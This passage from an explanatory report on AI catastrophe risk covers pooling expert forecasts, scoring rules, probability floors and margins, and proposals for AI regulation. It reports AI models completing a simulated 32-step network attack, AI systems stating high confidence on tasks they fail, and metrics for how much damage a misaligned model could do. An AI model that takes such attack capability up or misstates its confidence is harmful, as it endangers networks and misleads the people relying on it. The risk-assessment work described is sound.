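Some floors exist for purely technical reasons. Tammet and colleagues set a minimum of one in a million for pooled probabilities because they score each pooling rule as if it were betting, and a bettor who staked everything against an event would lose it all if the event happened. This is a reason to exclude zero, but one in a million is too low to change any figure in the table above.

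### Experts who share their sources

If three colleagues of the expert at 30% join the panel after reading the same report and also answer 30%, the arithmetic mean rises from 7.2% to 15.8%, the geometric mean from 0.74% to 3.3%, and the median from 1% to 17.5%. If three colleagues of the sceptic at 0.01% join instead, the median falls to 0.055%. People often choose the median because one extreme answer can't move it, but a group of experts who repeat each other can still move it a lot.

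More experts therefore do not always mean more evidence. By the formula used earlier for grouped test runs, 50 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent experts, and adding thousands more would not raise that above two. In Peng and colleagues' study, pools with learned weights matched or beat the best model in 11 of 16 comparison groups when they combined two models, in 12 when they combined three, and in 11 when they combined either four or five.

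One remedy is to ask experts which sources and arguments they relied on, pool the estimates within each group that shares them, and then pool the groups. The three colleagues at 30% would then leave the original result unchanged. Someone has to judge where one group ends and another begins, but equal weighting also involves a judgment, since it treats every expert as a separate source. Performance weights reduce the influence of unreliable experts, but they don't correct for shared sources, because a reliable expert may still add nothing new. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's method, which uses performance weights, had its clearest advantage when the pool of language models included unreliable ones.

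### Panels and test results

Analysts need the same care when they combine a panel's judgement with tests of AI models. Jackson and colleagues describe combining test data, incident records and expert judgement as an open problem, and note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test data and incident records. If a panel has read a test report, its estimates already reflect the results. SaferAI's method does this deliberately, by having experts estimate each quantity on the assumption that the AI can pass a given test.

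Bayes' rule gives a way to count a test result once:

Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a test result would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose a panel estimates the risk at 1% before the test, and the ratio is 3. The new estimate is 2.9%. If the panel had already seen the result and raised its estimate to 2.9%, applying the ratio again would count the result twice and give 8.3%.

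The mistake is harder to notice when the test result is reported as a finished probability. Suppose the panel estimates 2.9%, a separate analysis of model tests also gives 2.9%, and both started from 1%. If both relied on the same test, the combined answer is 2.9%. If they used independent evidence, the odds triple twice, and the answer is 8.3%. If the analyst multiplied the two odds without correcting for their shared 1% starting point, the answer would be 0.09%. The two reported numbers are the same in all three calculations, so the analyst needs to know the starting point and the evidence behind each.

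The cleanest procedure is to record the panel's estimate before the tests, publish the test results, and ask the panel how much more likely those results are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. This ratio is still a judgement, but critics can see it. When this procedure isn't possible, the analyst can ask the panel for one estimate after the tests and treat it as final, instead of averaging it with a second estimate based on the same tests.

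The estimates from the panel and the tests may also cover different events. Jackson and colleagues warn that models built from selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. If the tests imply a 0.4% chance of catastrophe through the modelled scenarios, and the panel puts the total at 1%, it would be wrong to average them to 0.7%. The analyst could instead ask the panel about only the remaining scenarios and add its estimate to the 0.4%.

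Scenarios can also overlap. Suppose two routes to catastrophe both require the same safeguard to fail, which has a 10% chance, and each also needs a separate step with a 50% chance. Each route then has a probability of 5%. Treating the routes as independent gives a 9.75% chance that at least one occurs, but the correct figure is 7.5% because both depend on the same failure. Tammet and colleagues show that with three or more overlapping routes, combining the final probabilities two at a time loses information needed for the right answer, so the analyst has to keep a list of the steps behind each route.

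### When to report the whole spread

Some disagreements are about how to read the same evidence, and pooling the estimates can reduce the errors. Others are about how the world works. The expert at 30% may think that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can control them, while the one at 0.01% expects AI to develop gradually, with companies correcting problems as they go. Neither thinks that 7.2% or 0.74% is about right, and later evidence is more likely to move the estimate towards one expert's figure than to confirm one in between.

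If the experts are equally likely to have the right model, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is still the correct probability for calculating expected harm. Murray and colleagues in effect pool their experts this way by drawing each simulated outcome from a randomly chosen expert. The resulting distribution shows whether the estimates cluster around one value or two.

The spread of the estimates also matters for decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 10% of the loss it would prevent. At a pooled probability of 7.2% it isn't worthwhile, and the expected cost of going without it is 7.2% of the loss. If research could first establish which expert was right, people would take the precaution only if it was the one who said 30%, and the average cost over the five possibilities would fall to 3.2% of the loss. The research would therefore be worth up to 4% of the loss, an enormous sum for a catastrophe.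 If all five experts had answered 7.2%, the pooled figure would be the same, but this reason to pay for the research would disappear because there would be no disagreement to resolve.

Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for keeping several risk models instead of merging them into one, because differences between the models' results show which assumptions matter most. They add that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank precautions in the same order. That shared ranking may be enough to decide which precaution to take first.

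When estimates are reported as a spread, a developer can quote the 0.01% and a campaigner the 30%, each with some justification. A spread also doesn't provide the single number needed for a law that takes effect at a certain level of risk. Publishing the arithmetic mean alongside all five estimates and their reasons would limit these problems, because readers could see that most of the 7.2% mean came from one expert and examine that expert's argument.

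## When a fixed floor makes an estimate better or worse

An institution may want to raise a pooled estimate to a minimum. This could be to make the estimate more accurate, make a decision safer, or give developers less room to manipulate the result. A floor can serve one of these aims and harm another. If the true risk is 0.1%, a floor of 1% makes the estimate ten times too high, but it also stops a developer from claiming that the risk is one in a million.

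### Accuracy of a single estimate

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk at 0.1% and a rule raises the figure to 1%. Call the true probability p. Under the quadratic score (the Brier score described earlier), the penalty for reporting x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. The average penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every report, so the better of two reports is the one closer to p. The midpoint between 0.1% and 1% is 0.55%. The floor therefore improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 0.55%.

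The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln(x) if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. Reporting 1% instead of 0.1% saves ln(0.01 / 0.001), or 2.303, if the event happens, and costs ln(0.999 / 0.99), or 0.00905, if it doesn't. The floor is better on average if

p × 2.303 > (1 − p) × 0.00905

This holds if p is above 0.00905 / (2.303 + 0.00905), or about 0.39%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns forecasters about extreme predictions using the same calculation for probabilities near 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

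A forecaster who knew the true probability p would report it under either the logarithmic or the quadratic score. But *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that proper scores need not rank imperfect forecasts in the same order. If p is 0.45%, a forecast of 1% has a better expected score than a forecast of 0.1% under the logarithmic score, but a worse one under the quadratic score.

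The break-even points differ because the two scores weight decisions differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a simpler score that depends only on whether a forecast is above or below a threshold, such as the risk at which a company would delay a release. Averaging this score over all thresholds produces either the quadratic or the logarithmic score, depending on the weights. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% matters only for decisions with thresholds between those two figures. The quadratic score weights these thresholds equally, so its break-even point is the midpoint. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.1% about ten times as much weight as one of 1%, which lowers the break-even point to 0.39%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.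 Most people who study catastrophes do, so 0.39% is probably the more relevant figure for them.

Nobody can observe p for an AI catastrophe, but the test also works with an analyst's average belief about p, because the expected penalty depends only on that average. Suppose an analyst's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but she thinks it has a 5% chance of being flawed and that the risk would be 10% if it were. Her overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, and the floor improves both expected scores. If the chance of a flaw is 2%, her overall probability is about 0.3%, and the floor makes both scores worse. In either case, she would expect to score best by reporting her overall probability, so on accuracy alone a floor is a crude substitute for a correction she could have made herself.

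### Zero estimates and the limits on forecasting platforms

The lower the original estimate, the smaller p can be for a floor to improve the expected logarithmic score. If the analyst's estimate is one in a million, a 1% floor helps whenever p is above about 0.11%. If the estimate is zero, it helps whenever p is above zero, because −ln(0) is infinite. A single wrong forecast of zero makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were. Under the quadratic score, if the event happens, an estimate of zero is penalized only slightly more than an estimate of 0.1% (1 versus 0.998), and a 1% floor on a zero estimate helps only if p is above 0.5%.

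*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) mentions that some statisticians have criticised the logarithmic score for its infinite penalty when an event given zero probability happens. But *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out that an insurer who took a zero probability literally would have to charge nothing for cover. This argument rules out zero for any event that could happen, but it gives no reason to prefer a floor of 1% to one in a billion.

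Forecasting platforms that use the logarithmic score avoid infinite penalties by limiting what people can enter. On yes/no questions, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its Baseline score is a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 points for answering 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast, so these limits keep scores between −897 and 99.9. For questions about a quantity, such as a date or a price, Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every forecast so that no outcome in the range has zero density.

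Forecasting platforms' lower limits on probabilities are input floors, although their purpose is to keep scores finite. They have little effect on election forecasts but a large effect on extinction forecasts. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. The lowest forecast Metaculus accepts is 0.1%, which is 1,000 times higher, so a forecaster who enters it could believe any probability from 0.1% down to zero.

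Researchers who score AI systems sometimes set the floor much lower. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) restricts every probability to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking the logarithm, which limits the penalty to 13.8. Some limit is necessary because AI systems often state confidence near 95% or 100%, even on tasks they fail.

The same paper also uses bounded scores, which need no limit on the forecast. One of them, Beta(2,4), is still a proper score even though its maximum penalty is 1/30 for missing an event and 1/60 for a false alarm. An institution that worries more about missed disasters than false alarms can therefore build this preference into the score without changing the forecasts.

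### Accuracy across many systems

A floor that makes one estimate less accurate might still make a set of estimates more accurate overall. Suppose a safety institute runs 100 independent trials on each of many AI systems and uses the observed failure rate as its estimate. A 1% floor changes only the estimates for systems with no failures, since a single failure already gives 1%. The table shows average results for systems with four true failure rates, with squared errors in squared percentage points.

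| True rate | Chance of no failures | Average estimate with floor | Squared error without floor | Squared error with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.00% | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.11% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 1.72% | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 5.01% | 4.75 | 4.70 |

The average estimate equals the true rate in every row when there is no floor. Adding the floor always makes the average too high, by a factor of ten for the safest systems. The squared error can still fall, because the floor raises some estimates that were much too low. It falls most for true rates around 1.5%. At 5% the floor hardly helps, since such systems almost always fail at least once in 100 trials.

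The net effect depends on how common each kind of system is. If half have a true rate of 0.1% and half 5%, the floor raises the average squared error from 2.42 to 2.76. More than 93% of the systems would have to be dangerous before the floor improved the average, because nearly all the systems with clean records are safe. In the half-and-half case, the average true rate among systems with no failures is 0.13%, which would be the most accurate estimate to give them.

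In general, a fixed floor improves the estimate when the average true rate among systems with clean records is more than half the floor. An institute could check this by testing a random sample of those systems much more thoroughly. Bank regulators have had similar data. In the German loan records, loans with an average reported default probability of 0.06% defaulted at a rate of 0.53%, so by the midpoint rule, any floor up to about 1% would have improved the estimate.

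### Floors on every step

When an estimate is the product of several steps, a floor on each step can raise the result far more than anyone intended. Suppose a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a probability of 1%. The chance of all four is one in 100 million. Raising each step to 5% may look like reasonable caution to someone reviewing a single step, but it raises the overall estimate to one in 160,000, which is 5⁴ or 625 times higher.

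*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how cautious assumptions compounded in American cancer regulation. If an estimate is the product of five factors and the assessor doubles each, the result is 32 times too high. The Environmental Protection Agency made cautious assumptions at nearly every stage. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and some of its estimates were for a person who spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which alone raised estimates from mouse studies about 13-fold. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, analysts considered two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest result was 35,000 times the lowest. The agency's standard procedure was to use the cautious value for each factor.

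Applying a single floor to the final estimate avoids the compounding. A regulator who doesn't believe any estimate below one in a million can raise the original one in 100 million to that level, and everyone can see that the rule multiplied the estimate by 100. The four separate floors have the same effect as a floor of one in 160,000 on the final estimate, which the regulator might have rejected if somebody had proposed it openly.

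Floors on individual steps can also be too weak. Some early studies of American nuclear plants used a minimum of one in 10,000 for each operator error, according to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from a research institute for the electricity industry. Three independent errors at that minimum have a joint probability of one in a trillion. To account for a single cause that could produce all three errors, the minimum has to apply to their joint probability. In its guide to good practice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests about one in 100,000, because it is hard to rule out rare events that analysts don't usually model, such as an operator's heart attack. EPRI describes such a minimum as a placeholder for causes nobody has thought of, and says that none of the values in use is based on objective evidence.

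Even a joint minimum can inflate the total if analysts apply it to many scenarios. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, describe two accident sequences that start with the same fault and differ only in the last of three operator errors. With a minimum of one in 100,000 for each, the total is two in 100,000. But if the minimum represents the chance of a heart attack, the same heart attack would cause both sequences, and the total should be one in 100,000. An AI risk model with 50 scenarios and a floor of 0.1% on each would imply a total of about 5%, even if the analysts had no evidence for any of them. If the floor represents unknown causes, analysts should apply it to the total instead of to each scenario.

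### Unequal costs of error

Missing a catastrophe is usually much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and this is the most common reason for wanting a high estimate. Let F be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of going without one that was needed. Taking the precaution is better on average if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or equivalently if p is above F / (F + M). If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If missing the catastrophe costs 199 times as much, it is 0.5%. Someone who acts at 0.5% is treating an unlikely event as most people would treat a probable one, and is right to do so.

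The threshold already contains the whole adjustment, so a floor on the estimate would count the same caution twice. Suppose the threshold is 0.5% and the best estimate is 0.1%. Going without the precaution has an expected cost of 0.001 × 199F, or about 0.2F. A 1% floor raises the estimate above the threshold, so the institution takes the precaution at an expected cost of almost F, about five times as high. If the threshold were 2% or 0.05%, the floor would not change the decision, because 0.1% and 1% would be on the same side of the threshold.

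For this reason Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be correct, and officials to decide how much to spend on avoiding harm. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 10 in 100,000. The weighted average is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely figure but only about a fifth of the cautious one.

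Cautious estimates can lead to a worse choice, as in the earlier example of the two contaminated sites. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare two chemicals, A and B. A has a known cancer risk of one in 10,000 per year. B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of one in 1,000. A regulator who looks at upper bounds will prefer A, although B's average risk is one in 20,000, half of A's. Even a person who hates uncertainty should choose B, since the only possible outcomes are getting cancer and not getting it.

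The case is less clear when many people could die at once. If a million people use chemical B, there is a 5% chance of about 1,000 cancers and a 95% chance of none, while A would cause about 100 for certain. Some writers argue that society should give extra weight to deaths in a single disaster. One proposal is to square the number of deaths, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would be as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt this, but their main point is that it would justify giving more weight to the harm, not changing its probability. The same applies to the belief that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. In the formula, that belief makes M larger and lowers the threshold, but it doesn't change p.

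Inflated estimates can also lose their effect. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who know the numbers are too high will start to discount them, each by a different amount. False alarms can themselves cause harm. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* gives the example of a forecast that overstates the chance of extreme inflation and makes people rush to spend before prices rise.

Risk analysts have long said that the two tasks should be kept apart, but the Mercatus Center (2012), an American think tank, complains that federal regulators have increasingly mixed them. Critics and regulators also disagree about how inflated official estimates are. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

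There is one kind of decision for which a cautious number is the right one to use. Sometimes an institution has to choose the size of a protection, such as a reserve fund, instead of whether to have it. Suppose the fund should be proportional to the risk, and each dollar of shortfall does k times as much damage as a dollar of excess. Adding a dollar is worthwhile as long as

k × (chance that the fund is too small) > chance that it is large enough

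The best size is therefore the smallest one with at least a k / (k + 1) chance of being enough. For the chemical with a 90% chance of the lower risk, if k is 5, the required chance is 83% and the institution should plan for one in 100,000. If k is 19, the required chance is 95% and it should plan for one in 10,000. Unequal costs can therefore justify a higher number, but how much higher depends on how uncertain the scientists are. If they were sure of the lower risk, no value of k would raise it. The calculation supports a margin that varies with uncertainty, and a fixed floor would give the same answer only by coincidence.

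### Developers who supply their own estimates

The case for unbiased estimates assumes that someone will supply them. A developer who expects a high estimate to delay a product has a reason to report a low one, and the bank studies described earlier suggest that firms in this position often do. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates the problem with a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he gains by exaggerating the chance of rain whenever this changes her decision.

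Ordinary scoring rules give a forecaster with a stake in the decision too little reason to be honest, especially about small probabilities. Suppose a developer believes that its system has a 2% risk, the regulator delays any system at 1% or more, and a delay would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer reports just under 1%, its expected quadratic penalty rises by about (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. To outweigh the cost of the delay, the regulator would have to set payments at about $5 trillion per unit of score, or about $128 billion per unit with the logarithmic score.

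Boutilier proposes first paying experts an amount that cancels their interest in the decision, then adding an ordinary score. Here the regulator would compensate the developer for the delay, and even a small reward for accuracy would then favour honesty. But the regulator would have to know what the delay costs, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows the expert's interests only roughly, truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed, though the expert's gain from misreporting is limited. Paying a company public money because its product is dangerous would also be hard to defend politically.

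A regulator can set a floor without knowing the developer's motives, but the floor's usefulness depends on the kind of decision. For a yes/no decision with one threshold, a floor either fails to stop the manipulation or replaces the estimate. If the regulator delays systems at 1% or more, a developer facing a floor of 0.5% can still report 0.9% and avoid the delay. A floor of 1% delays every system, so there is no point in asking for an estimate.

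Floors work better when the consequence rises gradually with the estimate, as bank capital requirements do. If a developer had to pay a fee proportional to its reported risk, reporting 0.1% instead of a true 2% would save it 95% of the fee. A 0.5% floor would reduce that saving to 75%, which weakens the incentive to report a low number but doesn't remove it. The floor would also make a developer whose true risk is 0.1% pay five times what it should. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many developers would otherwise understate their risk and by how much. Where somebody other than the developer can run the tests, an independent estimate would reduce understatement more than a floor would.

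### Fixed floors and margins that shrink with evidence

The difference between a margin and a floor is easy to see for systems with no recorded failures. The table compares a 1% floor with the two methods described earlier for these systems, the average under a uniform prior and the 95% upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 1% floor | Average under a uniform prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
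| 10 | 1% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

After 100 clean trials, the floor is almost equal to the average under the uniform prior. After ten trials the floor looks far too low, and after 10,000 it is 100 times that average. A fixed floor is therefore most lenient, relative to the evidence, towards the developers that have tested least. It also gives them little reason to test more, because further clean trials cannot lower the estimate.

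However, a margin has to come from a sensible formula, and the one that Casellina and colleagues used gives a margin of zero after a clean record. They also suggest that a graded system of floors, which would vary with the amount of data, might lead to practically the same capital requirements as a single floor. Nobody has tested this, but if it were true, the graded system's added complexity would be hard to justify.

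Margins are also easier to manipulate than floors. A developer could run 10,000 nearly identical trials and claim the bound of 0.03%, even though they might provide little more information than a few dozen independent ones. A supervisor has only one number to check with a floor. To check a margin, the supervisor has to judge how much the trials overlap as well as count them, and judging overlap takes expertise and access to the tests.

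There are no trials to count for a catastrophe, so the margin has to reflect the quality of the argument. Ord and colleagues' reasoning provides such a margin. In their example, the possibility of a flaw in a safety argument adds one in a million to the calculated risk. If a second, equally reliable argument independently reaches the same conclusion, the chance that both are flawed is 1,000 times smaller than the chance that the first is. If nothing else changes, the addition falls to one in a billion. Under a fixed floor of one in a million, the second argument would not change the estimate. But the numbers in this margin are themselves judgements, and a developer would be tempted to call two arguments independent when they share an assumption.

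Nuclear analysts have tried two designs between a fixed floor and a full margin. One, the French method MERMOS, adds a residual probability of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for failures that nobody has imagined, according to EPRI. If two plants have modelled risks of one in 100,000 and one in a million, adding one in 10,000 raises the estimates to 1.1 in 10,000 and 1.01 in 10,000. The safer plant still has the lower estimate, whereas a floor of one in 10,000 would have made the two equal.

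The other design treats the floor as a trigger for review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minimum for joint operator errors applied "unless otherwise justified", so an analyst with good evidence could go below it. Presley and colleagues think the Commission may have meant it mainly as a prompt to check whether the analyst had overlooked a link between the errors, but many people came to treat it as an absolute limit.

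## Proposals to use floors in AI regulation

As of late 2026, none of the best-known rules for advanced AI appears to set a numerical minimum for an estimate of probability or severity. The main ones are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The numbers in the two American laws define which events count as catastrophic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) summarises the definition as a risk that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can still estimate the chance of such an event at one in a billion. SB-53 penalises developers only for breaking their own safety frameworks, and as of July 2026 Anterola and colleagues knew of no instrument that enforced a common minimum across companies.

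### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale ("systemic") risk and compare the results with measurable tiers set in advance. They may give these estimates in words, such as "moderate", and a numerical floor can't be applied to those.

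Developers also choose the tiers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to write a framework with a "description and justification" of its criteria for acceptable risk. The signatory then uses those criteria to decide whether to proceed with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it. Two companies can therefore both follow the Code but accept different levels of risk.

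Signatories to the Code must include a safety margin when they apply their risk acceptance criteria. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, improvements to the model after testing and people getting around safeguards, but the Code doesn't set its size. This is a margin of conservatism rather than a floor. Suppose a developer accepts a risk of up to 1% and estimates 0.6%. It can release the model with a margin of 0.3 percentage points but not with one of 0.5. The developer proposes the limit, the estimate and the margin, so a regulator who thinks the release is unsafe may have to dispute each of them.

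The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". It applies this principle only to risk identification, where developers should extrapolate trends in adoption and research, and does not instruct them to raise an uncertain probability. Another principle makes the required scrutiny proportionate to the risk, so a low estimate can reduce a developer's work. Banks had a similar incentive to report low default probabilities.

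Pooled forecasts have a narrow role in the Code. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a probability distribution and draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts made with other companies. These estimates concern the date of a capability, not the chance of harm. A cautious limit would also have to cap how late the estimated date could be, rather than set a floor, because the danger lies in expecting the capability too late.

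### Reserves, buffers and expected harm

Several proposals would bring more of the banking system into AI regulation. Under the simplest, a developer would hold a reserve equal to a share of its revenue from tokens, the small units of text for which it charges customers. Independent researchers would produce or check the measurements that place each model in a tier. The percentages are only illustrative:

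| Type of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialised, with formal proofs that cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General, with standard tests passed and outside audits | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

Nobody estimates a probability of catastrophe in this scheme. The lowest rate, 1%, works like an output floor because it applies even to the safest model. A company with $10 billion of token revenue would hold at least $100 million for a model in the first tier and at least $2 billion for one in the third. But a model used only internally earns no token revenue, so its reserve is zero at any percentage. The bank formula also gives zero when the probability of default (PD) is zero. Here, the zero reserve applies to models that may be the most dangerous, because developers often use their most capable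 systems internally before releasing them.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts with those internal systems. "Macro-prudential" regulation looks for risks that build up across a whole industry, such as a weakness that several companies' models share. Mehta proposes three measures, which developers would report to a government coordinator. The first, effective compute-at-risk, stands for how much damage a misaligned model could do:

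Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1. An autonomy score of 1 means that the model is as autonomous as the most autonomous system so far, and reach is scored the same way against the most widely deployed model. The second measure counts hours of expert attack on the model, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing by a fully independent team that can only send the model queries count as 200. An internal team with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 would reach the same total in 400 hours. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

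The system sets a floor on one of these inputs, although none of them is a probability or a severity. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so the formula would give it almost no risk. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum reach for any model above a certain level of capability. For example, a model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.001 would score 0.08. With a reach floor of 0.05, it would score 4, which is 50 times as high. This floor has a clearer justification than the one in banking, because reach can grow quickly once staff connect a model to other systems.

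However, the relative scale shifts when the largest reach grows. If the most widely deployed model reaches a billion people, a floor of 0.05 corresponds to 50 million. If another model later reaches two billion, the same floor corresponds to 100 million, and a model that still reaches 500 million people falls from a reach of 0.5 to 0.25. Its score halves although it is as dangerous as before. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the scale in a base year.

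Developers would also be tempted to choose favourable values for autonomy and reach. Mehta proposes standard tables for these factors, public disclosure of both the developer's score and the standard score, and outside audits. He compares the tables to the output floor in banking, but they would act as a floor only if a rule limited how far the developer's score could fall below the standard score, as Basel III does with its 72.5% minimum. Without such a limit, outsiders could see the gap between the two scores, but developers would not be required to close it.

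Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, stay closest to the bank formula. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, and their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. For an AI agent (a system that takes actions instead of only giving answers), they replace probability of default, loss given default and exposure at default with three counterparts:

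Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the agent's action can affect. The calculation is based on the rules financial firms follow when checking the models they use, so the firm that deploys the agent would normally make the estimates. The formula allows the firm to enter a probability of zero, so a floor would have to be a separate rule.

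For example, an agent might have a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in a day, the action might destroy 20% of what it affects, and the agent might have access to $50 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a day. If a regulator sets a floor of 1% on the probability, the calculated harm rises to $100,000 a day. The firm can still bring that figure back to $10,000 by reducing the agent's access from $50 million to $5 million. A floor on one factor therefore preserves the full incentive to reduce the others, and access is easier to verify than the chance that an agent will misbehave.

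### A floor next to a risk threshold

Many proposals for AI set a risk threshold above which a developer must add safeguards or delay a release, rather than charging developers in proportion to risk. A floor has a very different effect on a threshold than on a proportional charge. Anterola and colleagues studied how to make such thresholds comparable between companies. For cyberattacks, they calculate the expected annual harm in much the same way as SaferAI's risk models, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and multiply the difference by a factor for exposure. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, is lower if only vetted customers can use it, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download and modify it.

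Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the expected harm is below $1 billion a year. If the feared event would cause $200 billion of damage, its annual probability must be below 0.5%. The table shows the expected harm for three systems with different estimated probabilities.

| Floor on the probability | System A (0.01%) | System B (0.2%) | System C (2%) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $400 million | $4 billion | A and B |
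| 0.001% | $20 million | $400 million | $4 billion | A and B |
| 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million | $4 billion | A and B |
| 1% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | None |

Only the floor of 1% changes any decision, and it amounts to a ban, because no developer can get permission whatever its evidence.

A floor can do more when the possible damage differs between systems. If the probability can't go below a fixed minimum, a system can pass only if

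Possible damage < threshold / floor

With a threshold of $1 billion and a floor of 1%, the limit is $100 billion. System A could still qualify if its developer more than halved the damage it could do, perhaps by keeping it away from power grids and payment systems. The floor in effect turns a limit on expected harm into a cap on potential harm. That may be sensible for a technology whose failure rate nobody can measure, but a regulator should then defend the $100 billion cap directly.

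The cyber estimates show how hard it is to know which side of a threshold a floor lies on. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To stay below their reference level of $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. If a developer vets its customers and estimates an exposure of 1%, the expected harm is $679 million. But if the regulator distrusts such claims and assumes an exposure of at least 2%, the expected harm is about $1.36 billion. No vetting scheme could then pass, even if an audit showed that it worked perfectly.

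But the 1.5% break-even exposure is very uncertain. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm rises and falls with that figure. Across that interval, the break-even exposure ranges from 7.4% down to 0.74%. A floor of 2% would forbid every release if cybercrime costs $500 billion, but not if it costs $100 billion. The researchers also assumed, without a published source, how much exposure each kind of access allows.

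Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as deceptive emails, which defenders can also use AI to counter. Removing those attacks would still leave about $18 billion. The $1 billion reference comes from the American legal definitions, where it applies to a single incident, while the calculation adds up many small crimes over a year. Crossing it therefore doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose a number.

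They also use "floor" to mean the lowest level of capability at which every company should have to add safeguards. Their proposed trigger for cyber risk is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's policy had a cyber threshold that led to extra safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A common trigger would have applied to both models, and it doesn't depend on the dollar estimates.

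However, a single lucky success is enough to set off the trigger. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower limit of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, any success meets that requirement. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. A rule meant to require more than one success would have to say so. The test can also miss a real capability, because a model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. A regulator should therefore fix a much larger number of attempts in advance.

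### How insurers price a risk without a loss record

Insurance would give someone other than the developer a financial reason to estimate the risk well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory cover against AI catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the proposal, but he also describes how insurance can fail.

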